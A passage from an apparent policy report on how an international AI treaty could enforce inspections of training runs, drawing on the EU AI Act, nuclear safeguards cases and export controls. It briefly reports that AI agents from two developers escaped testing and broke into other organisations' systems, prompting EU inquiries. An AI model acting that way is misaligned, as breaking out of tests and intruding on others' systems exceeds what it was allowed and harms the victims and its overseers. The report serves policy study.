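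An AI treaty could include a similar sanction. An administrator with authority over staff and systems could open the logs from inside the company, which a fine can't do. A four-month appointment would also outlast the 69-day run. The administrator would need to understand the company's computing systems and keep its secrets from competitors, so the inspectorate would have to choose candidates before a dispute arose.

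Withdrawing nuclear material is easier than confiscating chips would be, because under article 86 the Euratom Community owns the most sensitive nuclear material and companies only have the right to use it, while chips belong to whoever bought them. Euratom also doesn't cover military uses of nuclear energy, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2005 in a case about a British naval training reactor. The member states that accepted these intrusive inspections had kept their weapons programmes out of them.

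### What the EU can demand from an AI developer

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, direct powers over companies that offer *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules, and the act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The declared run in the earlier example used twelve times that amount. According to the Commission's information site, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can learn of a model before its release.

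*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and a purpose. If the answers aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* lets it request access for these tests through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

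The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what this access may include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its testers can have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. This would help an AI inspectorate, because a developer that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

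Outside experts must disclose whether they have worked for the developer, or shared owners or staff with it. The Commission looks at their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one, unlike a state that receives chemical inspectors.

After an evaluation, the Commission may tell a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can receive this fine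 just for ignoring a request for information. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million, three times the maximum for obstructing a competition inspection.

### Whether the Commission can enter the building

None of these articles lets the Commission enter a general-purpose model developer's premises. The reference to hosting infrastructure probably means logging in to the machines rather than visiting them, because article 92 concerns technical means of access. That reference covers the machines that host the model, which may not be the ones that trained it. To find an undeclared training run, the Commission would have to request the logs under article 91 and rely on the developer to send authentic ones.

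The EU added a separate power of entry when it amended the act in July 2026. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared it to the powers in competition law. The power applies to AI systems, the finished products, and not to models as such. The AI Office supervises a system directly when one company or corporate group developed both the system and the model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement and border management.

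According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep the records they need. If the company resists, the national authority must help and call the police where appropriate. If a national judge has to approve the entry, the judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion but can't see the AI Office's file, a rule that comes from Roquette Frères.

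A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would normally count as such a system. Inspectors who suspected a breach could therefore enter the developer's Dublin office and look for records about the chatbot. But the power covers only the premises of an "operator", which the act defines as a company that develops, uses, imports or distributes an AI system, or that has one of a few similar roles. In the earlier three-state example, the owner of the data centre only rents out chips. Unless the owner also has one of those roles, the AI Office couldn't use this power to enter the building where the training took place, even if it were in the EU.

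### Reaching a developer outside Europe

Many leading developers are American, and article 54 of the act lets the Commission reach them through a representative in the EU. A company from outside the EU must appoint this representative in writing before it offers a general-purpose model there. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. The Commission can write to the representative as well as the developer, or instead of the developer.

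The arrangement prevents the problem in the New TV case, where nobody could prove that the right person had received the order. But the representative may be an outside firm that has the paperwork but no access to the model. Such a firm can pass on a request for source code but can't fulfil it. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns the Commission but leaves it with nobody in Europe to write to until the developer appoints a replacement.

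The Commission's strongest threat against a foreign developer is to exclude it from the European market. This threat works only while the developer wants to sell there. A company that trained a model in the United States only for American customers or for its own use would have little reason to comply with the Commission's orders.

### The first information requests

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, and in May it was still relying on companies to give it access voluntarily. OpenAI had offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

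The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

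Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it less clear whether they were binding. In competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, and the same is true under the new rules on AI systems. Mondaq nevertheless describes the August requests as legally binding, and the text of the act supports this. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and states that the developer "shall supply" the information, and article 101 backs this with fines. A developer could still argue that the title misled it, and no court has ruled on the question.

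The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the autumn it sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). The companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

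As her remark suggests, a developer can answer a written request honestly and still leave out an incident it hasn't noticed. An inspector with access to the logs might find it.

Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that article 55 also makes developers of the riskiest models assess and reduce risks that arise during development. This duty supports the Commission's position if the model or an earlier version is already on sale in Europe, but it is a less convincing argument if the company has never offered the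 model there. An AI treaty meant to cover development would need to state that its duties begin when training starts, not when the model is sold.

KultureGeek reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but not quickly. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The company can then challenge any fine at the Court of Justice.

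### Records on a foreign server

Developers' records are often in another country, and states have found ways to demand them without sending anyone abroad. In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo!, which had no office in Belgium, to identify the users of certain email accounts. Yahoo! replied that he should go through the American authorities. Belgium's highest court disagreed in 2015 and upheld a fine of €44,000. It reasoned that Yahoo! took part in Belgian economic life, and that the order required it to deliver information in Belgium without sending Belgian officials to act in the United States. On this view, a production order doesn't break the territorial rule from the Lotus case, though a search of Yahoo!'s servers would.

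The Commission takes a similar approach. In April 2024 it inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, because it suspected that Chinese subsidies distorted competition. It demanded the contents of employees' mailboxes on servers in China. The companies said that Chinese law might prevent them from complying and asked the EU courts to suspend the demand. The president of the General Court refused in August 2024, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in March 2025. Both found that the companies had not shown that Chinese law prevented them from complying. An AI inspector in a European office could similarly demand logs stored in another country, but could not go there to collect them if the company refused.

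The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, makes such demands a standard procedure in criminal cases. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send a *European Production Order* directly to a company that offers data storage or communications services in the EU, such as a cloud provider, wherever its servers are. The company must have an office or legal representative in the EU to receive the order.

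The company normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as an immediate threat to someone's life. The Commission estimated that a traditional request from one government to another took ten months on average. The authority can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension, while it prepares a production order. An AI inspectorate could likewise order a company to preserve logs and then to hand them over.

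An order for basic information about a customer is easier to get than one for the content of the customer's files. For content, a judge has to approve the order, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authority issuing the order usually also has to notify the country where the company's representative is based. That country then has ten days to object, for instance because the order would seriously violate fundamental rights or press freedom. Except in an emergency, the company can't release the data until the ten days have passed or the country has said it won't object.

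A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it still refuses, the authority must ask the country where the company's representative is based to enforce the order. That country has five working days to decide whether to recognise the order, and can then require the company to comply. Sending orders directly saves time when companies cooperate, but a government still has to enforce them when companies refuse.

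An AI inspectorate couldn't use this regulation itself, because the orders serve criminal proceedings in member states. But if those states made an undeclared training run a crime with a long enough sentence, their prosecutors could use the orders to get evidence from cloud providers. They would normally have to ask the developer for its own files first, unless this might harm the investigation. The regulation also doesn't oblige a cloud provider to decrypt anything, so it wouldn't solve the earlier problem of checkpoints that only the developer can open.

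Foreign law can still obstruct these orders. A company that believes an order would make it break another country's law can object within ten days. If the authority insists, a court in the authority's country weighs the interests involved and may uphold the order. If it does, the company has to break one law or the other. American providers could face this problem often, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what they can disclose to foreign authorities. The same act prevented The Gambia from getting the evidence it wanted from Facebook.

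### The Gambia's request to Facebook

In November 2019, The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar's army and its supporters had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages connected with the military, including one belonging to its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, but kept copies of the material.

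The Gambia hoped that private messages between officers would help prove that the officers had intended genocide. The World Court could not order Facebook to release them. Its statute requires it to go through a country's government to get evidence from that country. So in June 2020, The Gambia applied to a federal court in Washington, D.C., under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets American courts order people and companies in their district to produce evidence for a "foreign or international tribunal".

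Facebook objected that the request was too broad and that the Stored Communications Act forbade it to disclose users' communications. The act makes exceptions for American criminal investigations, among others, but not for a civil case or a case at the World Court.

In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled largely for The Gambia. The act protects communications that a provider stores temporarily or as a backup. Faruqui reasoned that Facebook's copies were no longer backups, because Facebook had permanently removed the originals from its platform. He ordered the company to release the deleted material and records of its internal investigation into the accounts. He also found it ironic that Facebook presented itself as a defender of privacy.

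Facebook asked a more senior judge, James Boasberg, to review the decision. In December 2021 Boasberg overturned the order to release the communications, holding that the act still protected them after Facebook had taken the accounts down. Faruqui's interpretation was troubling because it would have let a provider free itself from the act just by closing a customer's account. But Boasberg's ruling meant that a state with a genocide case before the World Court could not get evidence that an American company had deliberately preserved.

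A cloud provider could rely on the ruling to refuse to release a developer's checkpoints, but the act gives much less protection to records about the developer as a customer, such as bills and probably the logs of which chips it used. The act also doesn't prevent a company from releasing its own files, so an inspectorate that wanted the checkpoints should seek an order against the developer.

An inspectorate might also have trouble using section 1782, because it would have to count as a tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission counted when it decided competition cases, though the Commission had told the judges it didn't want this help. In 2022 the Court added that the law covers only bodies with governmental authority, which excludes private arbitrators. An inspectorate that only gathered facts might not qualify, but one that also ruled on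 breaches of the treaty probably would. Even then, an American judge could refuse, because the law permits such orders but doesn't require them.

### How much depends on the member states

The Commission's orders to companies work partly because it can also act against states. If a member state failed to send police to a resisting company, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine states that ignore its judgments. The Yugoslavia tribunal could only report Croatia to the Security Council. An AI inspectorate would be in a similar position unless its member states agreed to penalties against themselves.

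The Commission also relies on member states to collect fines from companies. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes its fines enforceable there. The national authority only checks that the Commission's decision is genuine, and local officials then collect the money under national law. This works well if the company has bank accounts or property in the EU. If it has neither, the Commission would need help from another country, and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

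An inspectorate backed by states with large markets could probably get documents from most big developers without their home states' help, because few would want to lose their customers in those markets. It could set short deadlines, require companies to preserve their logs and, if they didn't answer, assume the facts least favorable to them. Developers with no customers or assets in those states could ignore it. Developers' home governments might also resist. Bloomberg notes that a formal EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

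Physical entry depends on the host state in all these examples. A competition inspector with a formal decision and a Euratom inspector with an order from the Court's president both need the national authorities if the owner refuses entry. The EU has limited what those authorities can question before they act. An AI treaty could do the same by having each member state promise to enforce the inspectorate's orders within hours. The state's judges would check only that the order is genuine and the force proportionate. If a data centre were in a state that hadn't joined, the inspectorate could still order the company to send its records, but it could not call on that state to force entry if the company refused to let an inspector in.

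## What happens when the host state refuses

A state can join an AI treaty, promise to admit inspectors and still fail to get them into a data centre. The data centre's manager may be defying the government, the government may lack the legal authority or the staff to overrule him, or it may want the inspectors kept out. These cases look the same to an inspector at the gate, but each calls for a different response.

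If the company resists but the state helps the inspectors, the state has kept its promise, and the warrants, fines and police described earlier should be enough. The company could still cause dangerous delays, as Hoechst did when it kept European inspectors out for more than ten weeks. The treaty would therefore also need short deadlines and a way to preserve the logs.

A state without the necessary law or staff needs help more than punishment. A small country might host a huge foreign-owned data centre and have nobody in government who can read a scheduler log. The OPCW found in 2003 that many members had not passed the laws required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gave them two years and offered help with drafting, but many still missed the deadline. An AI treaty could avoid some of this by forbidding members to host large clusters until their inspection laws are in force. In the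 meantime, the inspectorate could lend engineers and the government could ask the company to consent to inspection.

If the government itself blocks access, it has broken the treaty, and no one inside the country can lawfully overrule it. Governments have reasons to disguise a refusal, and can do so by letting a company's appeal drag on or claiming that their constitution requires a new statute. International law doesn't accept domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but inspectors still need to know whether the legal obstacle is real so they can decide whether to send lawyers or report a breach. They can test the claim by offering help. A government that really lacks the necessary law can set a date for passing it and let inspectors watch the site from outside in the meantime.

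### From a governing board to the Security Council

The IAEA has the most developed procedure for dealing with a state that blocks inspectors.

1. The inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board's 35 member states decide by majority vote whether the state has failed to comply. No country has a veto.
3. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem, and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
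4. The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise the use of force. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so the Board has a lot of discretion at the second step. The Board can also withdraw technical assistance and recommend that the state lose its membership rights, but it can't impose trade sanctions.

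A permanent member can veto Council action on a refusal, but it can't easily stop the Council from discussing one, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. On 27 October 2026, Russia and China voted against an agenda that included Iran's nuclear programme. They lost by 11 votes to two, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and the meeting went ahead.

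The veto in the UN Security Council is a serious problem for AI inspections, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and both countries can veto sanctions, including those against themselves. The Council could sanction Finland for turning inspectors away from a data centre, but if the United States did the same in Virginia, it could veto the sanctions.

An organisation can also impose its own penalties without the Council. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria over chemical weapons. Four years later, OPCW members, none of whom had a veto, voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. But Syria's government did not cooperate with inspectors any more than before, probably because keeping its secrets mattered more to it than voting. An AI body would need to be able to withhold something its members valued more than a vote.

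### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and the others to a new UN commission. Iraq could not freely export oil again until the Council was satisfied that it had disarmed.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to reach trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. That September another team found documents about a nuclear weapons programme and refused to give them back, so the Iraqis held its members in a Baghdad car park for four days. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks, and the team that finally got in found nothing of interest. The inspectors still oversaw the destruction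 of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

Iraq stopped cooperating altogether in October 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and none returned for nearly four years. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, which supported Iraq's claim that the inspectors were spies.

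In November 2002 the Council unanimously demanded immediate and unrestricted access. Iraq agreed as American troops gathered nearby. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no evidence of revived nuclear, chemical or biological programmes. They asked for more time. The United States and Britain sought a further resolution to support an invasion, dropped it when France threatened a veto, and invaded in March 2003 without it. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

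Inspectors in Iraq had the widest access when the Security Council was united and an army was ready to act, and no AI inspectorate is likely to have that support against a major power. Iraq also shows the danger of reading too much into a refusal. Saddam Hussein had few banned weapons left to hide, but he apparently wanted his enemies, especially Iran, to think he might still have some. The presumption suggested earlier, that unexplained chips were training a model, could justify switching off the chips, but starting a war on that basis would be reckless.

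### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to contain nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors in.

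In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, and its Board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained.

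North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In spring 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history from the fuel rods. In October the United States agreed to arrange two new power reactors and supply fuel oil, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. The deal put off the disputed inspection until much of the first new reactor was complete, but it collapsed in 2002, before construction reached that stage. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

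The freeze stopped known plutonium production for eight years, which the Board and the Council had not managed to do. But North Korea got the deal by refusing an inspection, and the evidence disappeared during the talks. Governments that bargain over access to a data centre should first insist that the host state preserve the evidence. A treaty should also require a notice period for withdrawal longer than the time needed to train a large model, and keep existing inspection duties in force until that period ends.

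### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). On 2 July, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (IAEA, 2026).

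At first Iran let inspectors into some facilities. By February 2026 they had visited nearly all the undamaged ones at least once but none of the bombed ones, Newsday reported. A second war began on 28 February. In June the Board formally declared access "essential and urgent". Later that month, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that Grossi had signalled his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of an interim deal between Iran and the United States, but the visits did not take place.

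The Board waited nearly 15 months after its finding before reporting Iran to the Security Council. The agency's statute requires this report, but the Board repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a statement by four Western governments in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to three to report Iran, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, Iran's allies, voted against the report, and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged that their veto power made concrete action by the Council unlikely.

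Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, though 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026). In 2006, after a similar report from the Board, the Council had followed the same procedure and imposed sanctions on Iran with Russia's and China's support.

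In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the IAEA's only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency does not know how much survived, and in a November report it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material from peaceful uses (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

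Eslami's argument doesn't release Iran from its agreement, but governments that host data centres will notice it. A declaration that lists the location, power supply and chips of every large cluster would also help an enemy choose targets. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites. An AI treaty could include a similar promise, which would remove fear of attack as a reason, or a pretext, for refusing inspections.

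### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from those sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that continuation.

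France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" mechanism in August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The UN Secretariat regards the sanctions as back in force since 27 September 2025. Russia and China say the three governments never validly triggered the mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. As of September 2026, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair, according to The National (2026).

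Snapback solved the voting problem, but governments still have to apply the sanctions. A similar rule could work better for AI if it depended on fewer countries. For example, an AI treaty could require its members to stop supplying advanced chips to a state a few days after the inspectorate certified a refusal, unless a large majority voted to continue supplying them. If all the countries that make the chips had joined, the refusing state's allies could do little to prevent the cutoff.

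### How American inspectors got into Chinese audits

The United States has already used access to its markets to open another country's private firms to inspection. A US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including auditors abroad. Dozens of countries allowed these inspections, but for more than a decade China did not, citing its sovereignty and state secrets. In April 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, which was listed in New York, revealed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales.

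Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2020. If the regulator could not inspect a company's auditor for three consecutive years, the US had to ban trading in the company's shares. In December 2021 the regulator found that Chinese authorities were preventing full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 250 Chinese companies had shares listed in the United States. The first bans would have followed in 2024.

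On 26 August 2022, the United States and China signed an agreement that let American inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The American regulator had complete access for the first time, and in December 2022 it withdrew its finding against China. In seven of the eight audits, the inspectors found that the auditor had approved accounts without enough evidence.

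Inspections continued in 2023 and 2024 without a new finding of obstruction. In December 2022, Congress had strengthened the threat of a ban by cutting the period before it takes effect from three years to two. If Chinese authorities block the inspectors again, the regulator can make a new finding, and the two-year period restarts.

The threat worked because China wanted its companies to keep their access to American investors and could satisfy the United States without exposing anything it considered vital. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have kept their auditors' papers away from American inspectors. Similarly, an AI treaty enforced through market access might open commercial developers to inspection while the most sensitive laboratories gave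 up foreign customers to avoid it.

### Two steps of 60 days

The US Commerce Department checks whether foreign buyers are using American goods as they promised, and it needs the host government's cooperation for these *end-use checks*. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and long delayed many of them. On 7 October 2022, the US department adopted a policy for governments that prevent checks.

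If a government hasn't allowed a check within 60 days of the request, the department begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, suppliers can't use licence exceptions to ship to it, and they need a written statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. After another 60 days without a check, the department begins moving the company to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence for goods the listing covers, and the department often refuses one.

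China began to allow more visits, and in December 2022 the department took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia didn't cooperate, and nine Russian companies moved to the Entity List. Russia had much less to lose, because the United States had already cut off most advanced exports to it after its invasion of Ukraine.

An AI treaty would need a much shorter timetable. If inspectors requested access on the first day of the 69-day training run in the earlier example, the first penalty would come nine days before the run ended, and the second would come 51 days after it ended. The audit law would allow two years. An AI treaty could start restricting supplies within a week.

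### Chips, cloud services and customers

The supply of advanced chips depends on a small number of firms in a few countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The United States can also control many foreign-made chips because their production uses American technology. An inspectorate controls none of this, so its member states would have to promise to act on its findings.

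A chip embargo stops a country from expanding its computing power but has little effect on the chips it already has. At the 0.45% annual failure rate reported earlier, a cluster of 50,000 chips would lose about 225 in its first year without replacements, which would barely slow a training run. An embargo would hurt a government planning to build ten new data centres, but not one that only wanted to finish a single model.

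Cloud services are faster to cut off, because a provider can close a customer's account within minutes. This is useful when the chips and the developer are in different countries. In the earlier three-state example, the developer's home state might refuse to let inspectors see the training code. The host state could then order the data centre to suspend the run until the home state relented, which would also hurt the developer when a delay did the most harm. But cutting off cloud services would not stop a government from hiding work in its own data centres, because that work does not need a foreign cloud.

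Restricting access to foreign customers would put pressure on companies that sell abroad. The European Commission can already take a model off the European market, and other governments could refuse to license products from uninspected laboratories. A developer that earns billions of dollars abroad would have a strong reason to press its government to admit inspectors, but a military laboratory would not, because it has no customers.

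### When the main supplier refuses

These measures work best against countries that import chips and cloud services, and are weakest against the United States, which supplies them. If it turned inspectors away, the Netherlands could in theory withhold chipmaking machines from its suppliers, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. But both are allies that rely on the United States for their defence, and most of their businesses and ministries use American software, so they would probably hurt themselves more than the United States. European governments could more realistically threaten American developers' sales, but that would invite tariffs.

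A threat to withhold advanced chips has less force against China, because the United States has restricted its supply since 2022 and Chinese firms have responded by developing their own. An offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections might achieve more than another threat. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

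Reciprocity is probably the best incentive for the United States and China to accept inspections. The United States admitted Soviet inspectors to the plant in Utah because it wanted its own inspectors at Votkinsk. If either side refused inspections under an AI treaty, the other could close its data centres to inspectors in response. Each government would then have a reason to cooperate as long as it wanted to see the other's training runs. Reciprocity would also make the treaty fragile, because a single serious refusal could end inspections in both countries.

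### Companies that want to comply

When a government blocks inspectors, supply measures mostly punish companies. In February 2022 the Commerce Department put two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, on the Unverified List because it could not check them. The parent company's shares fell more than a fifth in one day. American officials had not accused the company of misusing anything, and it could not arrange the checks without its government. The department removed both subsidiaries from the list later that year after completing the checks.

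Part of the purpose of restricting companies is to make them complain to their government. This assumes the government listens to them, and it is unfair to a company that has no influence. A treaty could reduce the harm by letting a company avoid restrictions if it moved its large training runs to a country that admits inspectors, or if it gave inspectors the records from a foreign office. Giving inspectors the records could be illegal at home. A Chinese developer, for instance, might need approval under the Data Security Law from the same government that was refusing the inspection.

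Suppliers could impose penalties in stages, first stopping sales of chips for new clusters, then suspending large training runs on foreign clouds, and cutting off services to hospitals and other ordinary customers last. The refusing government's own laboratories should face every restriction from the beginning, since the government is responsible for the refusal.

### The charge of coercion

Critics can object that withholding supplies is coercion by powerful states. Only countries that control something scarce can do it, and they would be punishing others for refusing inspections that nobody could force on them. The supplier countries might also use the inspectorate to hold back competitors. A country that imports all its chips could reasonably ask why it should open its laboratories when the five recognised nuclear powers have kept most of theirs closed to the IAEA.

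Critics have limited support in international law. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. States are generally free to stop trading with each other unless they have promised otherwise, for example in a trade agreement, though a lawful measure can still be unfair.

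A better reply is that members of an AI treaty would agree to the penalties in advance. A state that joins to buy chips, and promises inspections in return, can hardly complain if it loses the chips when it breaks that promise. This distinguishes a treaty penalty from the American audit law and the end-use policy, which one country wrote and applied alone. The reply is convincing only if the inspectorate, not the supplier, decides whether a state has refused, and the accused state can challenge that decision before a neutral panel.

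It also depends on whether states have a real choice about joining. If a few governments control all the advanced chips and sell them only to members, a poorer country may have to accept whatever terms they offer. The suppliers could make those terms fairer by giving importing countries a say in how the inspectorate works and by guaranteeing chips to members that comply. Above all, they would have to accept the same inspections at home. An importing country would have good reason to reject a treaty that let American inspectors into its data centres but exempted American data centres from inspection.

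## What the AI treaty proposals provide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far smarter than humans, has published two article-by-article drafts of an AI treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed in November 2025. The two drafts share their article numbers and much of their wording but differ on who inspects and who can block an inspection.

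Both proposals are mainly bans, and inspection is secondary. Besides the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, Article IV puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision and does not restrict smaller ones. The declared run in the earlier example used 120 times the limit, so inspectors would have to stop it rather than check it. They would spend most of their time confirming that chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

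Under Article V, each government has 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. The government then updates its list at least every 90 days. Large data centres stay where they are. Private owners keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely. MIRI chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

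The duties in both drafts fall on states. Each government must keep its own training within the limits and not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. A company's obligations would come from national law.

### Who goes into the building

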